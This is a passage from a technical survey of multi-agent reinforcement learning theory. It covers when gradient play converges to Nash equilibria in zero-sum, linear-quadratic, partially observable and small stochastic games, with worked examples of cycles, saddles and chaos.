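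$$\text{(distance from the best return)} \;\le\; \text{constant} \times \lVert \text{gradient} \rVert^2,$$

known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition (in its constrained form, which allows for the edges of the permitted range). Because the gradient can't fade while a player is still far from its best reply, the fast player stays close to its best reply throughout. The slow player is then in effect solving an ordinary minimisation problem, in which it minimises the most that its opponent can get. The final policies are an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium after a number of rounds that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the game. Here "size" means the size of the whole game tree, which itself grows exponentially with the number of moves.

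### Why the proofs stop at two players with opposite interests

Liu and colleagues' proof needs the equilibrium to pull the players in from everywhere. For a two-player zero-sum game with equilibrium $\pi^*$ and any current policies $\pi$,

$$\left[J_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) - J_1(\pi)\right] + \left[J_2(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) - J_2(\pi)\right] \ge 0.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, $\pi_1^*$ guarantees player 1 at least the value of the game, and $\pi_2^*$ guarantees player 2 at least minus that value. The current returns add up to zero, so the players' average gain from each switching alone to its equilibrium strategy is never negative. With the regulariser, this gain grows with the distance from equilibrium. A good learning rule does almost as well over time as any fixed strategy, including the equilibrium strategy, so the players can't stay far from equilibrium for long.

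With general payoffs the inequality can fail. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, but if both currently choose B, each would lose 1 by switching to A alone, and the sum is −2. One might hope that this only happens because there are several equilibria. But take the three-player game from Hart and Mas-Colell's proof, whose only equilibrium has every player choosing A with probability ½. If the players are at $\tfrac12 + d_1$, $\tfrac12 + d_2$ and $\tfrac12 + d_3$, the sum of their gains from switching to ½ is

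$$2\,(d_1 d_2 + d_2 d_3 + d_3 d_1),$$

which is negative whenever the three deviations add up to zero without all being zero. In exactly those directions, gradient play spirals outwards.

Kalogiannis and Farina's proof depends on zero-sum payoffs at a different step. Let $x$ be the slow player's parameter and $y^*(x)$ the fast player's best reply. As $x$ changes, the slow player's return changes at the rate

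$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial J_1}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy^*}{dx}.$$

The slow player's strategy affects its payoff directly and through the fast player's reply $y$, but gradient play follows only the direct effect. In a zero-sum game the indirect effect is zero, because the fast player's slope in $y$ is zero at its best reply and the slow player's slope in $y$ is the negative of that. With general payoffs the indirect effect usually isn't zero, so the slow player climbs in the wrong direction or stops in the wrong place. A third player adds another problem, since the two faster players are then playing their own game and may not converge.

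Lu, Zhu and Zhao (2025), in *Divergence-Regularized Discounted Aggregation*, show what one has to assume to prove convergence with many players, any payoffs and hidden state. In their rule, which runs in continuous time, each player keeps a score $y_i$ for every action at each of a finite number of decision points. The score follows the action's current advantage $v_i$ while old values fade, and the policy is a softmax of the scores around a base policy:

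$$\dot y_i = v_i(\pi) - y_i, \qquad \pi_i(a) \;\propto\; \pi_i^{\mathrm{base}}(a)\, e^{y_i(a)/\epsilon}.$$

The policies provably converge to a rest point exponentially fast in any region where the game's outward push, measured by $\lambda$, is weaker than the regularisation $\epsilon$. In the three-player game with a uniform base policy, the players spiral in if $\epsilon$ is above ¼ and out if it is below. With $\epsilon = \tfrac14$, a player chooses an action that is worse by 0.25 about 27% of the time, so regularisation strong enough to guarantee convergence can leave the players far from their best replies.

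To remove this error, Lu and colleagues run the process in rounds and use each round's rest point as the next base policy. If these rest points converge, their limit is an exact Nash equilibrium, but the proof assumes that the rule without regularisation has only one rest point. This assumption excludes games with more than one Nash equilibrium, including the rescuers' game with the large penalty and most games in which the players must coordinate.

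## Linear-quadratic games, where the equilibrium can be calculated

For most of the games so far, nobody knows the equilibrium before training, so it is hard to tell whether a run ended in the right place. Linear-quadratic games are the main exception. Control engineers use them to model several controllers acting on one physical system, such as the cars in a convoy or the generators on a power grid. Even when the payoffs are fully general-sum, one can calculate the equilibrium from matrix equations and compare a learner's endpoint with it. These games also extend the one-player problem in which gradient learning is best understood. Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that a single player's gradient steps reach the optimum from any start that keeps the system stable, so if learning fails with several players, the cause is the interaction between them.

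### The equations

The state is a vector $z_t$ of real numbers, which every player sees for now. Each player multiplies the state by a matrix of its own, called its gain, to get its action:

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + \sum_i B_i u_{i,t}, \qquad u_{i,t} = -K_i z_t.$$

Gradient play adjusts the gains $K_i$ to reduce each player's cost,

$$f_i = \mathbb{E} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left( z_t^\top Q_i z_t + u_{i,t}^\top R_i u_{i,t} \right).$$

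The matrix $Q_i$ sets player $i$'s penalty for each kind of deviation of the state from zero, and $R_i$ sets the penalty for acting. With the gains fixed, the state follows the closed-loop dynamics $z_{t+1} = \bar A z_t$, where $\bar A = A - \sum_j B_j K_j$. The costs are finite only if the state shrinks towards zero over time.

From a state $z$, player $i$'s total future cost is $z^\top P_i z$, where

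$$P_i = Q_i + K_i^\top R_i K_i + \bar A^\top P_i \bar A.$$

Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, write the gradient as

$$\nabla_{K_i} f_i = 2\left(R_i K_i - B_i^\top P_i \bar A\right)\Sigma_K, \qquad \Sigma_K = \mathbb{E}\sum_t z_t z_t^\top.$$

The bracket compares the added control cost of a slightly stronger action with the future cost it would save. The factor $\Sigma_K$ weights each direction of the state by how much the state moves in that direction.

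At an equilibrium every player's bracket is zero. These conditions and the equations for the $P_i$ make up the coupled Riccati equations, "coupled" because $\bar A$ contains every player's gains. A computer can solve them by guessing the gains, working out each $P_i$, updating the gains and repeating. The Nash gap can also be computed exactly, without training a new player. If the other players' gains are fixed, player $i$ faces a one-player linear-quadratic problem, and an ordinary Riccati equation gives its best deviation among all policies, including nonlinear ones.

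### One state and two players

Let the state be a single number that starts at 1, give the game two players, and set $A$ and every $B_i$, $Q_i$ and $R_i$ to 1. Then $\bar A = 1 - K_1 - K_2$, and player $i$'s cost is

$$f_i = P_i = \frac{1 + K_i^2}{1 - \bar A^2}.$$

Equal gains $K$ form an equilibrium if $2K^3 - 3K^2 - 2K + 1 = 0$, and the only solution that keeps the system stable is $K \approx 0.355$. There is no equilibrium with unequal gains.

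Suppose both players start with a gain of 0.3. Then $\bar A = 0.4$ and $P_i = 1.09/0.84 \approx 1.298$, so the gradient is $2(0.3 - 1.298 \times 0.4)/0.84 \approx -0.52$. A step of size 0.1 raises each gain to about 0.352.

| Gain of each player | Cost of each player | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 (start) | 1.298 | 0.023 |
| 0.352 (after one step) | 1.232 | 0.00007 |
| 0.355 (equilibrium) | 1.229 | 0 |
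| 0.414 (lowest total cost) | 1.207 | 0.021 |

Both players would be better off with a gain of 0.414 than at the equilibrium. But each is penalized only for its own control effort, while both benefit when the state stays near zero. So if one player kept its gain at 0.414, the other would do better by lowering its own to about 0.32.

The derivative matrix at the equilibrium has eigenvalues of about 8.0 and 1.7, so gradient play converges to the equilibrium from nearby starting points for any step size below about 0.25. Players with tiny steps also can't cycle, because each player's cost is convex in its own gain. This convexity makes gradient play shrink the area of every small patch of starting points, whereas the area inside a closed loop would have to stay constant. In two-player games, such cycles therefore require a state with more than one component.

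### How several equilibria arise

If $A = 3$, so that the state triples at every step when nobody acts, and everything else stays at 1, the game has three equilibria. In one, both players have a gain of about 1.30 and a cost of about 3.21. In the other two, one player has a gain of 2.22 and a cost of 6.65, while the other has a gain of 0.45 and a cost of 1.35. Somebody has to keep the system stable, and a player has little reason to help if the other is already doing most of the stabilizing. With these cost weights, the unequal equilibria appear once $A$ exceeds $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$.

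The even split is now a strict saddle, with eigenvalues of about 20.7 and −0.61, and both lopsided equilibria are attracting. If the steps are small and the players start with different gains, the player with the larger gain ends up supplying most of the control. Their total cost is then 8.0, compared with 6.4 at the even split.

For states with more than one component, Mazumdar and colleagues knew of no general conditions that make the equilibrium unique.

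### Randomly sampled games

Mazumdar and colleagues proved that, if the starting state varies in every direction, the stationary points of a linear-quadratic game are exactly its Nash equilibria. The proof fixes the other players' gains, which leaves player $i$ with a one-player problem where a zero gradient implies an optimal gain. So gradient play can't converge to a stationary point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, as it can when players have limited memory. It can still fail to converge, because some equilibria are strict saddles, which gradient play almost surely avoids.

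To find out how common such games are, they sampled two-player games with two state components and one action per player, so each player had two numbers to learn. They drew the four entries of $A$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and fixed the rest as follows:

$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\; B_2 = \begin{pmatrix}b\\1\end{pmatrix},\; Q_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; Q_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&q\end{pmatrix},\; R_1 = 0.01,\; R_2 = r.$$

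For each setting of $b$, $q$ and $r$, they drew 1,000 matrices $A$, solved the Riccati equations, and computed the eigenvalues of the derivative matrix at the equilibrium. The share of games whose equilibrium was a strict saddle ranged from 0 to about 25%, and was highest at $b = 0$, $q = 0.01$ and $r \approx 0.35$.

These settings create a strong conflict because player 1 cares almost only about the second component of the state and player 2, when $q$ is small, almost only about the first. With $b = 0$, player 2 cannot push the first component directly. The 25% is for the worst costs Mazumdar and colleagues tried, and a different sampling design could give a very different share. They report at least 5% for every $q$ and $r$ they tested at $b = 0$, but no cases when they varied $b$ from −0.5 to 0.5 with $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$. These results seem to conflict, since that range includes $b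 = 0$.

They then ran gradient play in two of the games, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium with a step size of 0.05. In each game the players moved away from the equilibrium and ended in a limit cycle, which was the same for different starting points. Averaging the policies over the cycle did not give the equilibrium, although averaging works in some zero-sum games. In one of the games the unstable eigenvalues are about $-0.01 \pm 0.08i$, so a small displacement from the equilibrium takes roughly 2,000 rounds to grow by a factor of $e$. A run of a few hundred rounds that started nearby would look as if it had converged.

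### Three ways to steady learning

**Noise in the dynamics.** Hambly, Xu and Yang proved in 2023 that natural policy gradient converges to the equilibrium of a game with a fixed number of steps, from any starting gains, if random disturbances to the state are large enough relative to other features of the game. Additive noise doesn't appear in the Riccati equations, so it doesn't change the equilibrium gains.

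The effect of the noise itself is less clear. In these games, natural policy gradient divides $\Sigma_K$ out of the gradient, and additive noise enters the exact gradient only through $\Sigma_K$. With exact gradients, the noise therefore doesn't affect the updates, and the condition seems mainly to define which games the proof covers. The noise does change the path of ordinary gradient steps, but it can't make every equilibrium stable. In the one-state game with $A = 3$, it multiplies both players' gradients by the same positive number, so the even split remains a saddle.

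uz Zaman, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Optimization finds Nash Equilibrium in Regularized General-Sum LQ Games*, point out that a more general condition, diagonal dominance, can take the place of the noise condition, and that enough noise alone may not secure it. Diagonal dominance means roughly that each player's own effect on its gradient outweighs the combined effect of the others. Noise also has a price, since every player pays for the disturbances and the gradient estimates become more variable.

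**Entropy regularisation.** uz Zaman and colleagues add to each player's cost $\tau$ times the relative entropy, a measure of how far its random policy is from a fixed reference (a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1). In the equilibrium of this regularised game, each action is normally distributed around a linear function of the state. The bonus in effect adds $\tau/2$ to the price of acting, so each player reacts less strongly to the others. The equilibrium is unique if

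$$\tau > 2\,\gamma_B^2\,\gamma_P\,(N-1),$$

where $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_P$ are the largest sizes of the matrices $B_i$ and $P_i$, and $N$ is the number of players. Under a slightly stronger condition, their algorithm approaches the equilibrium by a constant factor per round. It isn't plain gradient play. The players work backwards from the last step and, at each step, repeatedly switch to their best replies.

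Meeting the threshold can change the equilibrium substantially. In the one-state game with all coefficients equal to 1 and a long horizon, the threshold is about $\tau = 3$. This lowers the equilibrium gain from 0.355 to 0.27 and gives the players' actions a standard deviation of about 0.6 even when the state is zero. Gradient play converges in this game even with $\tau = 0$, so the threshold is sufficient but far from necessary for convergence. If a game's own $\tau$ is too small, the players can add an extra $\delta$, which leaves a Nash gap of order $\delta$ in the original game. They can't make this gap arbitrarily small, because $\tau + \delta$ must exceed the threshold.

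**Guidance from a rough model.** Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, charge each player for departing from a guiding policy with gains $\check K_i$. If $e_{i,t}$ is the difference between player $i$'s action and the one that the guide would choose in the same state, the charge is

$$\rho\, \mathbb{E} \sum_t e_{i,t}^\top R_i\, e_{i,t}.$$

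They proved that any guide that keeps the system stable will do if $\rho$ is large enough, because the penalty then outweighs the unstable part of the derivative matrix. The players converge locally to gains near the mixture

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\check K_i + \frac{1}{1+\rho}K_i^*,$$

where $K_i^*$ are the true equilibrium gains. The bound on the remaining difference also shrinks as $\rho$ grows. More weight thus buys more stability at the cost of more bias, and in the limit the players simply copy the guide.

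A small weight on the guide may be enough. In the one-state game with $A = 3$, placing the guide at the even split makes the even split attracting once the weight $\rho$ exceeds about 0.26. In Li and colleagues' test game, gradient play went into a limit cycle without guidance, but a weight of 0.001 brought the players close to the true equilibrium, even though the researchers had deliberately biased the guide.

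For nonlinear games, they build the guide during training. They simulate 10 or 20 steps under the current neural-network policies, approximate the game around that path by a linear-quadratic one, solve for its equilibrium, and use the first action as the guide. They tested this on three cars merging into one lane and on a simplified basketball game with three attackers and three defenders. In both tests, guided players earned higher total rewards, with less variation between runs, than players trained for the same computing time with four standard neural-network methods.

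These results show faster learning, but total reward doesn't measure how close the players are to equilibrium. In the table above, the pair of gains with the lowest total cost has a Nash gap of 0.021, and the equilibrium has a higher total cost.

### Games that are nearly potential games

Stability is easier to prove if the players influence one another symmetrically. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Plank and Zhang, 2026) studies games in continuous time over a fixed period. Each player controls its own randomly disturbed state and sees only that state, but its cost depends on everyone's states. For example, each member of a group may want to stay close to certain others. This is a limited form of partial observation because no player's actions affect another player's state, similar to the decoupled games of Jordan and Kamgarpour.

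If every pair of players $i$ and $j$ put the same weight on the distance between them, the game is a potential game. Plank and Zhang proved that independent gradient steps then converge to an equilibrium from any bounded starting policies. The work grows in proportion to the number of players $N$ and to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Their proof requires the potential function to be convex and each player's gradient to be rescaled by the variance of its state.

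When interactions are asymmetric, the players converge to an approximate equilibrium with an error of order $N C^2$, where $C$ is the largest total mismatch that any one player has with the others. As the number of players $N$ grows, this error vanishes only if the mismatch within each pair shrinks faster than $1/N^{1.5}$.

In simulations, the bound seems pessimistic. Plank and Zhang simulated ten players on random one-way networks, in which player $i$ may care about $j$ while $j$ ignores $i$. At a connection probability of one half, a typical player has four or five mismatched links, so $N C^2$ is in the hundreds. Yet within 40 rounds the players came about as close to the exact equilibrium as they did on symmetric networks.

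### When the players cannot see the state

The best policy for a single player with linear measurements and normally distributed noise is to estimate the state with a Kalman filter and multiply the estimate by the same gain it would use if it saw the state. The filter combines a prediction with each new measurement. An equilibrium in which each action is linear in an estimate is harder to obtain when several players receive different measurements, because each must also estimate the others' estimates.

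Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues (2014), in *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information*, found a class of two-player games where this difficulty disappears. They assume that the beliefs implied by the players' shared information don't depend on the players' policies. This holds, for example, if each player learns the other's measurements and actions at most one step late. The shared belief is then a normal distribution whose covariance is known in advance and whose mean follows a fixed update rule.

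The planners in the shared-information approach described earlier therefore need to track only the mean, and they can solve a series of one-shot games, working backwards from the last step. With quadratic costs that meet certain conditions, each one-shot game has exactly one equilibrium among all strategies, including nonlinear ones, and it can be found by solving linear equations. The full game can still have other equilibria, and Gupta and colleagues describe a two-step game with a continuum of them. Equilibria outside their construction either depend on details of the shared history beyond the mean or contain plans that a player would not want to carry out if the situation arose.

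Without their assumption, one player's actions can shift another's beliefs, and players can mislead each other. In a one-shot example, player 1 knows a number $x$, its estimate of the state, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It chooses $a$. Player 2 sees $a$ but not $x$, and chooses $b$. Their costs are

$$f_1 = (a - x)^2 + 2bx, \qquad f_2 = (b - x)^2.$$

Player 2 wants to match $x$. Player 1 wants its own action near $x$ but wants player 2 to move the opposite way. Player 1 plays $a = \alpha x$ and player 2 plays $b = La$. If player 1 must be sincere, with $\alpha = 1$, then $L = 1$ gives an equilibrium.

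Now suppose player 1 can choose any $\alpha$ except zero. Its best reply is $\alpha = 1 - L$, and player 2's is $L = 1/\alpha$, which recovers $x$ exactly. Both hold only if $\alpha^2 - \alpha + 1 = 0$, which has no real solution, so the wider class has no equilibrium. If the players take turns switching to their best replies, player 1 can go from doubling $x$ to halving it, then to reversing its sign, and back to doubling it. An equilibrium reappears only if player 1 may also choose $\alpha = 0$. Player 2 then learns nothing from player 1's action. Gradient play with small steps spirals into this equilibrium if it starts nearby.

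The cause is that an action of $0.001x$ reveals $x$ as fully as an action of $x$ does, but an action of zero reveals nothing. Because of this jump in information, payoffs may not change continuously with the policies, as standard existence proofs require. Linear policies may also be the wrong class to search. Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that even two players with a shared quadratic cost, linear dynamics and normally distributed noise can do better with nonlinear policies than with any linear ones.

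### A gradient method for shared measurements

In *A system-level approach to generalized feedback Nash equilibrium seeking*, Neto, Mulas and Corona (2025) avoid deception by making the noisy measurements public. Each player learns a response instead of a gain. The response is a list of numbers that sets how strongly the player's action reacts to a disturbance one step after it happens, two steps after, and so on up to a limit. The costs are convex in the responses, and a policy that produces the chosen responses is easy to reconstruct. In each round, every player takes a gradient step on its own responses, and a coordinator then moves the proposals to the nearest joint plan that is consistent with the dynamics, safety limits and communication delays.

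The method converges at a steady rate from any start if the pseudo-gradient $F$ of the costs is strongly monotone, meaning that for some $M > 0$ and all $x$ and $y$,

$$\langle F(x) - F(y),\, x - y \rangle \ge M \lVert x - y \rVert^2.$$

Convex costs do not guarantee plain monotonicity, the same condition with $M = 0$, although Neto and colleagues treat it as a consequence of convexity. The costs $\tfrac12(x + 1.5y)^2$ and $\tfrac12(y + 1.5x)^2$ are convex, yet they give the players the same gradients as the same-sign game with $b = 1.5$, in which gradient play diverges. One therefore has to compute $M$ for each game, using the formula from Neto and colleagues, and check that it is positive.

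They tested the method in a simulated power grid with nine players, each trying to steady its own part. The sensors measure only phase angles, with noise, and both actions and messages arrive one step late. The theory predicted that each update would multiply the distance to equilibrium by 0.99995. In the simulation, the policies settled within 10,000 updates, about 100 times faster than predicted. That many updates would take roughly nine hours on a real grid. The players learned while the grid was running, and the power lines stayed within their safety limits about 97% of the time during the first hour.

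This method also finds a slightly different kind of equilibrium. When a player computes its gradient, it holds the others' responses to the disturbances fixed. In a feedback equilibrium, it would hold their rules fixed, so they would react if it changed the state. In the one-state game with all coefficients equal to 1, the method gives gains of 0.366 instead of 0.355, and a player could still lower its cost by about 0.0007 by changing its rule. The difference is tiny in this game but may be larger in others.

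### Missing guarantees

Proofs for visible states don't carry over directly to players who learn their own filters. Suppose each player keeps a one-number memory $m_t$ and acts on it:

$$m_{t+1} = F m_t + G y_t, \qquad u_t = -C m_t,$$

where $y_t$ is its measurement. Its policy depends on $C$ and $G$ only through their product. At $C = G = 0$ its gradient is therefore zero, whatever the other players do. If the system is stable on its own, "everybody ignores their measurements" is a stationary point, even if each player could gain by reacting to them. The equivalence between stationary points and equilibria no longer holds. Doubling $C$ and halving $G$ also leaves the policy unchanged, so the eigenvalue test is inconclusive here, as it is for neural networks.

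Each positive result leaves out part of the problem. Gupta and colleagues calculate an equilibrium from a known model and don't study learning. Neto and colleagues need public measurements and a coordinator who knows the whole system. Plank and Zhang need each player to see its own state exactly and not to affect the others' states. There seems to be no proof for independent gradient learners who have private, noisy measurements of a shared state and conflicting costs.

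## Small games whose whole learning behaviour can be mapped

When a game has only a few states and actions, researchers can often do without a convergence theorem. They turn the learning rule into differential equations and solve these numerically from many starting points to see where each path settles. The method works for any payoffs, even when players cannot see the state. The resulting map shows the long-run outcomes, including cycles, and the basin of attraction of each.

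### From a learning rule to differential equations

Geng, Barfuss and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games*, study players who each have a policy (the actor) and a running estimate of what each state is worth to them (the critic). All players see the state. The derivation has three steps:

1. Every player keeps its policy fixed for a very large batch of moves, so that averages in the data equal their expected values and sampling noise disappears.
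2. The critic learns much faster than the actor, so it has the exact value of every state before the policies change noticeably.
3. The actor takes tiny steps, so its path follows a differential equation.

The policies must also be tables of probabilities. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ again be player $i$'s expected return from playing $a$ in state $s$, and $V_i(s)$ its average over the player's policy. With a suitable unit of time,

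$$\frac{d\pi_i(a \mid s)}{dt} = \pi_i(a \mid s)\left[Q_i(s,a) - V_i(s)\right] + \tau\, \pi_i(a \mid s)\left[-\ln \pi_i(a \mid s) - H_i(s)\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the entropy coefficient and $H_i(s)$ the entropy of the player's policy in state $s$. The first term makes better-than-average actions more frequent. Biologists call it the replicator equation and use it for the spread of strategies in a population. The second term makes rare actions more frequent.

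Without the entropy term, these equations are the small-step limit of the natural policy gradient that Yang and Doan studied. They update every state at full speed, even one that play never reaches, whereas plain gradient play updates rarely visited states more slowly. The basins on the map may therefore differ from those of plain gradient play.

### A prisoner's dilemma with three stable outcomes

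In Geng and colleagues' two-state prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other player $b_1$ in a good state or $b_2$ in a poor one, with $b_1 > b_2 > c$. If both cooperate, the next state is good. Otherwise it is poor. Without an entropy bonus, the game has three possible stable outcomes:

| Outcome | In the good state | In the poor state | Stable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Always |
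| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | $\gamma > c/b_1$ |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | $\gamma > c/(b_1 - b_2)$ |

Grim trigger is named after a strategy in repeated games that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. All three conditions follow from the theorem that a deterministic set of policies is stable if and only if, in every state, each player's chosen action has a strictly higher $Q_i$ than any of that player's other actions.

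If both players behave alike, the whole map fits in two equations. Let $x$ and $y$ be their probabilities of cooperating in the good and the poor state. Cooperating costs $c$ now, and if the other player cooperates too, the next state is good instead of poor. Without the bonus,

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(\gamma x D - c), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(\gamma y D - c), \qquad D = \frac{x(b_1-c) - y(b_2-c)}{1-\gamma(x^2-y^2)},$$

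where $D$ is how much more the good state is worth than the poor one. Take $b_1 = 5$, $b_2 = 2$, $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that all three outcomes are stable. Players who cooperate equally often in both states need to start above 0.61 to reach full cooperation. Players who choose at random start at 0.5 and end up always defecting.

Grim trigger has a very thin basin of attraction. When both players cooperate in the good state, that state is worth 40 more than the poor one. Cooperating in the poor state is then better than defecting if the other player cooperates there more than about one time in 36. This fits the finding in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) that grim trigger is fragile when players explore.

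An entropy bonus keeps every action in use. In the game that Geng, Barfuss and colleagues plotted, a moderate bonus led every path to a mostly cooperative outcome, while too large a bonus made the players act almost at random. The bonus's effect depends on the payoffs. With the numbers above, a coefficient of about 0.16 removes grim trigger, but no coefficient removes the outcome in which players mostly defect. This is because the bonus pulls players towards choosing each action half the time, where defecting still gives a higher payoff unless $\gamma(b_1 - b_2) > 4c$. If $b_1$ is 10 instead of 5, this condition holds, and players who behave alike end up cooperating from any start once the coefficient exceeds about 0.52.

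The same method covers finite-memory policies if the remembered past replaces the state. Geng, Chen and colleagues analysed a repeated game with benefit $b$ and cost $c$ in which players remember only the last round. Grim trigger is again stable if $\gamma > c/b$. "Win-stay, lose-shift" is also stable if $\gamma > c/(b-c)$. It cooperates after both players made the same choice and defects otherwise, so it recovers from mutual defection. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is never stable. Against it, a player does better by always cooperating if $\gamma > c/b$, and by always defecting if $\gamma$ is lower.

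### From cycles to chaos in matching pennies

Geng, Barfuss and colleagues also mapped a two-state version of matching pennies. In one state player 1 gets a point if the actions match and player 2 gets it if they differ. In the other state these roles are reversed. The state changes whenever player 1 chooses its first action. Without an entropy bonus, the policies never settled, and their motion depended on $\gamma$:

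- At $\gamma = 0$ each state is a separate game, and the policies go round closed loops.
- At $\gamma = 0.5$ the two states influence each other. The motion is quasiperiodic, a mixture of rhythms that never exactly repeats but remains predictable.
- At $\gamma = 0.95$ the motion is chaotic. A change of 0.001 in the starting policies eventually leads to a very different path.

They confirmed this with the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate. It is zero below a critical value of $\gamma$ and positive above it. In the chaotic case, simulated learners followed the equations at first and then drifted away, because chaos amplifies tiny sampling errors.

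With an entropy bonus, simulated players from random starting points all converged to choosing 50:50 in both states. Geng and colleagues explain this by proving that the bonus steadily shrinks the volume of any cloud of starting points, measured in the logarithms of the probabilities. Shrinking volume alone does not guarantee convergence, since the chaotic Lorenz system also shrinks volumes, so the evidence for convergence in this game comes from the simulations.

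In zero-sum games with one state, players who follow the replicator equation get their equilibrium payoffs on average even when their play is chaotic. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes large groups of players with closely aligned interests who learn with fixed step sizes. Their learning can also become chaotic, and their average payoffs are then lower than at equilibrium.

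### Players who see the state poorly

Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, extended the method to partially observable stochastic games. Their players have no memory by default and treat each observation as if it were the state. To average out the noise, one first calculates from the current policies how much time play spends in each state in the long run, $P(s)$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the state is $s$ when player $i$ observes $o$:

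$$B_i(s \mid o) = \frac{O_i(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} O_i(o \mid s')\,P(s')},$$

where $O_i(o \mid s)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s$. These beliefs determine the average reward and the next observation after each action, which is all that the learning rule needs. $P(s)$ depends on everybody's policies, so the meaning of an observation changes as the players learn.

Barfuss and Mann's players use Q-learning instead of gradient steps. They estimate the value of each action after each observation and use a softmax to choose higher-valued actions more often. They update in discrete rounds.

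One of the paper's games is a social dilemma in which each round is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt with equal probability. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Each player gets a signal of which game is being played, and the signal is wrong with probability $\nu$.

Illustrative payoffs show what noise can do. Suppose that in both games mutual cooperation pays each player 5, mutual defection pays 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. A lone defector gets 8 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in the stag hunt. With perfect signals, the best stable outcome is to cooperate only in the stag hunt, which is worth 2.5 a round. With noisy signals, defecting against a cooperator after the signal "prisoner's dilemma" is worth

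$$8(1-\nu) + 1\nu = 8 - 7\nu,$$

which is less than 5 once $\nu > 3/7$. Cooperating after both signals is then an equilibrium, and it pays 5.

Barfuss and Mann ran learning from 100 random pairs of starting policies at each noise level. A little noise lowered the players' rewards, because they sometimes defected in a stag hunt by mistake. Above a critical noise level, full cooperation became stable, and always defecting remained stable too. In a narrow range of noise levels, three outcomes with different rewards seemed to be stable. Learning was much slower near the critical level.

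The benefit disappears if only player 2 gets noisy signals. In the example with $\nu = \tfrac12$ for player 2 alone, player 1 defects in every prisoner's dilemma, and player 2's best reply is still to always cooperate. Player 1 earns 6.5 a round and player 2 earns 1. In Barfuss and Mann's simulations, the well-informed player also exploited the ill-informed one.

**Matching pennies.** In Barfuss and Mann's version, a keeper and a kicker each choose left or right. The keeper scores if they choose the same side, and otherwise the kicker scores. The players swap roles whenever player 1 chooses left as keeper or right as kicker. With perfect observation, learning was chaotic or cyclic, and it remained unstable at an observation noise level of 0.25. When the players could not tell the two roles apart at all, learning became steady and the rewards soon settled at zero.

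This case can be worked out by hand. If the players choose left with probabilities $p$ and $q$ whatever their role, and a point for one counts as −1 for the other, player 1's long-run average reward is

$$-(2p-1)^2(2q-1).$$

If $q$ is above ½, player 1 does best at $p = \tfrac12$, where player 2 is indifferent. Every such pair is an equilibrium among players who can't distinguish the roles, and gradient play converges to one of them. At $q = 0.8$, for example, the Nash gap is zero for these players, but player 1 could gain 0.6 a round if it remembered its own moves and worked out its role from them. Barfuss and Mann's players kept drifting towards $q = \tfrac12$, where this gain disappears, but they had not reached it after 1,000 updates, long after their rewards had levelled off.

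**Slow directions and cycles.** A one-player task shows how partial observation can slow learning. The player earns most by moving back and forth between two positions, but it sees only an unreliable signal of where it is. When this signal was wrong 49% of the time, the player's overall tendency to go left changed quickly, but the difference between its responses to the two signals changed very slowly. The reward stayed almost flat for a long time and then rose abruptly.

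With useless signals and little exploration, the player cycled forever between almost always going left and almost always going right, which gave it about the worst possible reward. The learning rule causes this limit cycle. If the player goes left with probability $p$, its average reward is $-(2p-1)^2$, so small steps along the exact gradient would take it to $p = \tfrac12$. When the player could also remember its last action, it learned within two updates to alternate between left and right, which is the best policy.

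### More players

The maps so far have at most a few dimensions. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied much larger games with one state and random payoffs. Studying random games can show what behaviour is typical, whereas the impossibility theorems rely on specially constructed games.

As in the rule of Lu and colleagues, each player keeps a fading score for every action and chooses by softmax. The scores fade at a rate $\alpha$, and an intensity $\beta$ sets how strongly the player favours high scores. With small steps, this gives the single-state case of the equation at the start of this section, with $\alpha/\beta$ as the entropy coefficient, so faster forgetting has the same effect as a larger bonus for random behaviour.

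If $\alpha/\beta$ was large, the players converged to a single point from any start. If it was small, the outcome depended on how their payoffs were related. Players with aligned interests reached one of many stable points, and players with opposed interests usually ended in cycles or chaos. Using methods from the physics of disordered materials, Sanders and colleagues calculated the boundary between these regimes for games with very many actions. When the payoffs of different players are unrelated, $N$ players settle on a unique point only if

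$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e(N-1)},$$

in units that allow for the size of the game. Their formulas also give the spread of a player's action probabilities at the boundary, relative to their average:

| Players | Smallest $\alpha/\beta$ for settling | Spread of action probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 131% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 53% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 16.4 | 10% |

With 100 players, learning settles reliably only if everyone plays almost uniformly at random, so it may settle far from a Nash equilibrium. Any amount of forgetting is enough to make learning settle in two-player zero-sum games, but a small amount is not always enough with three or more players.

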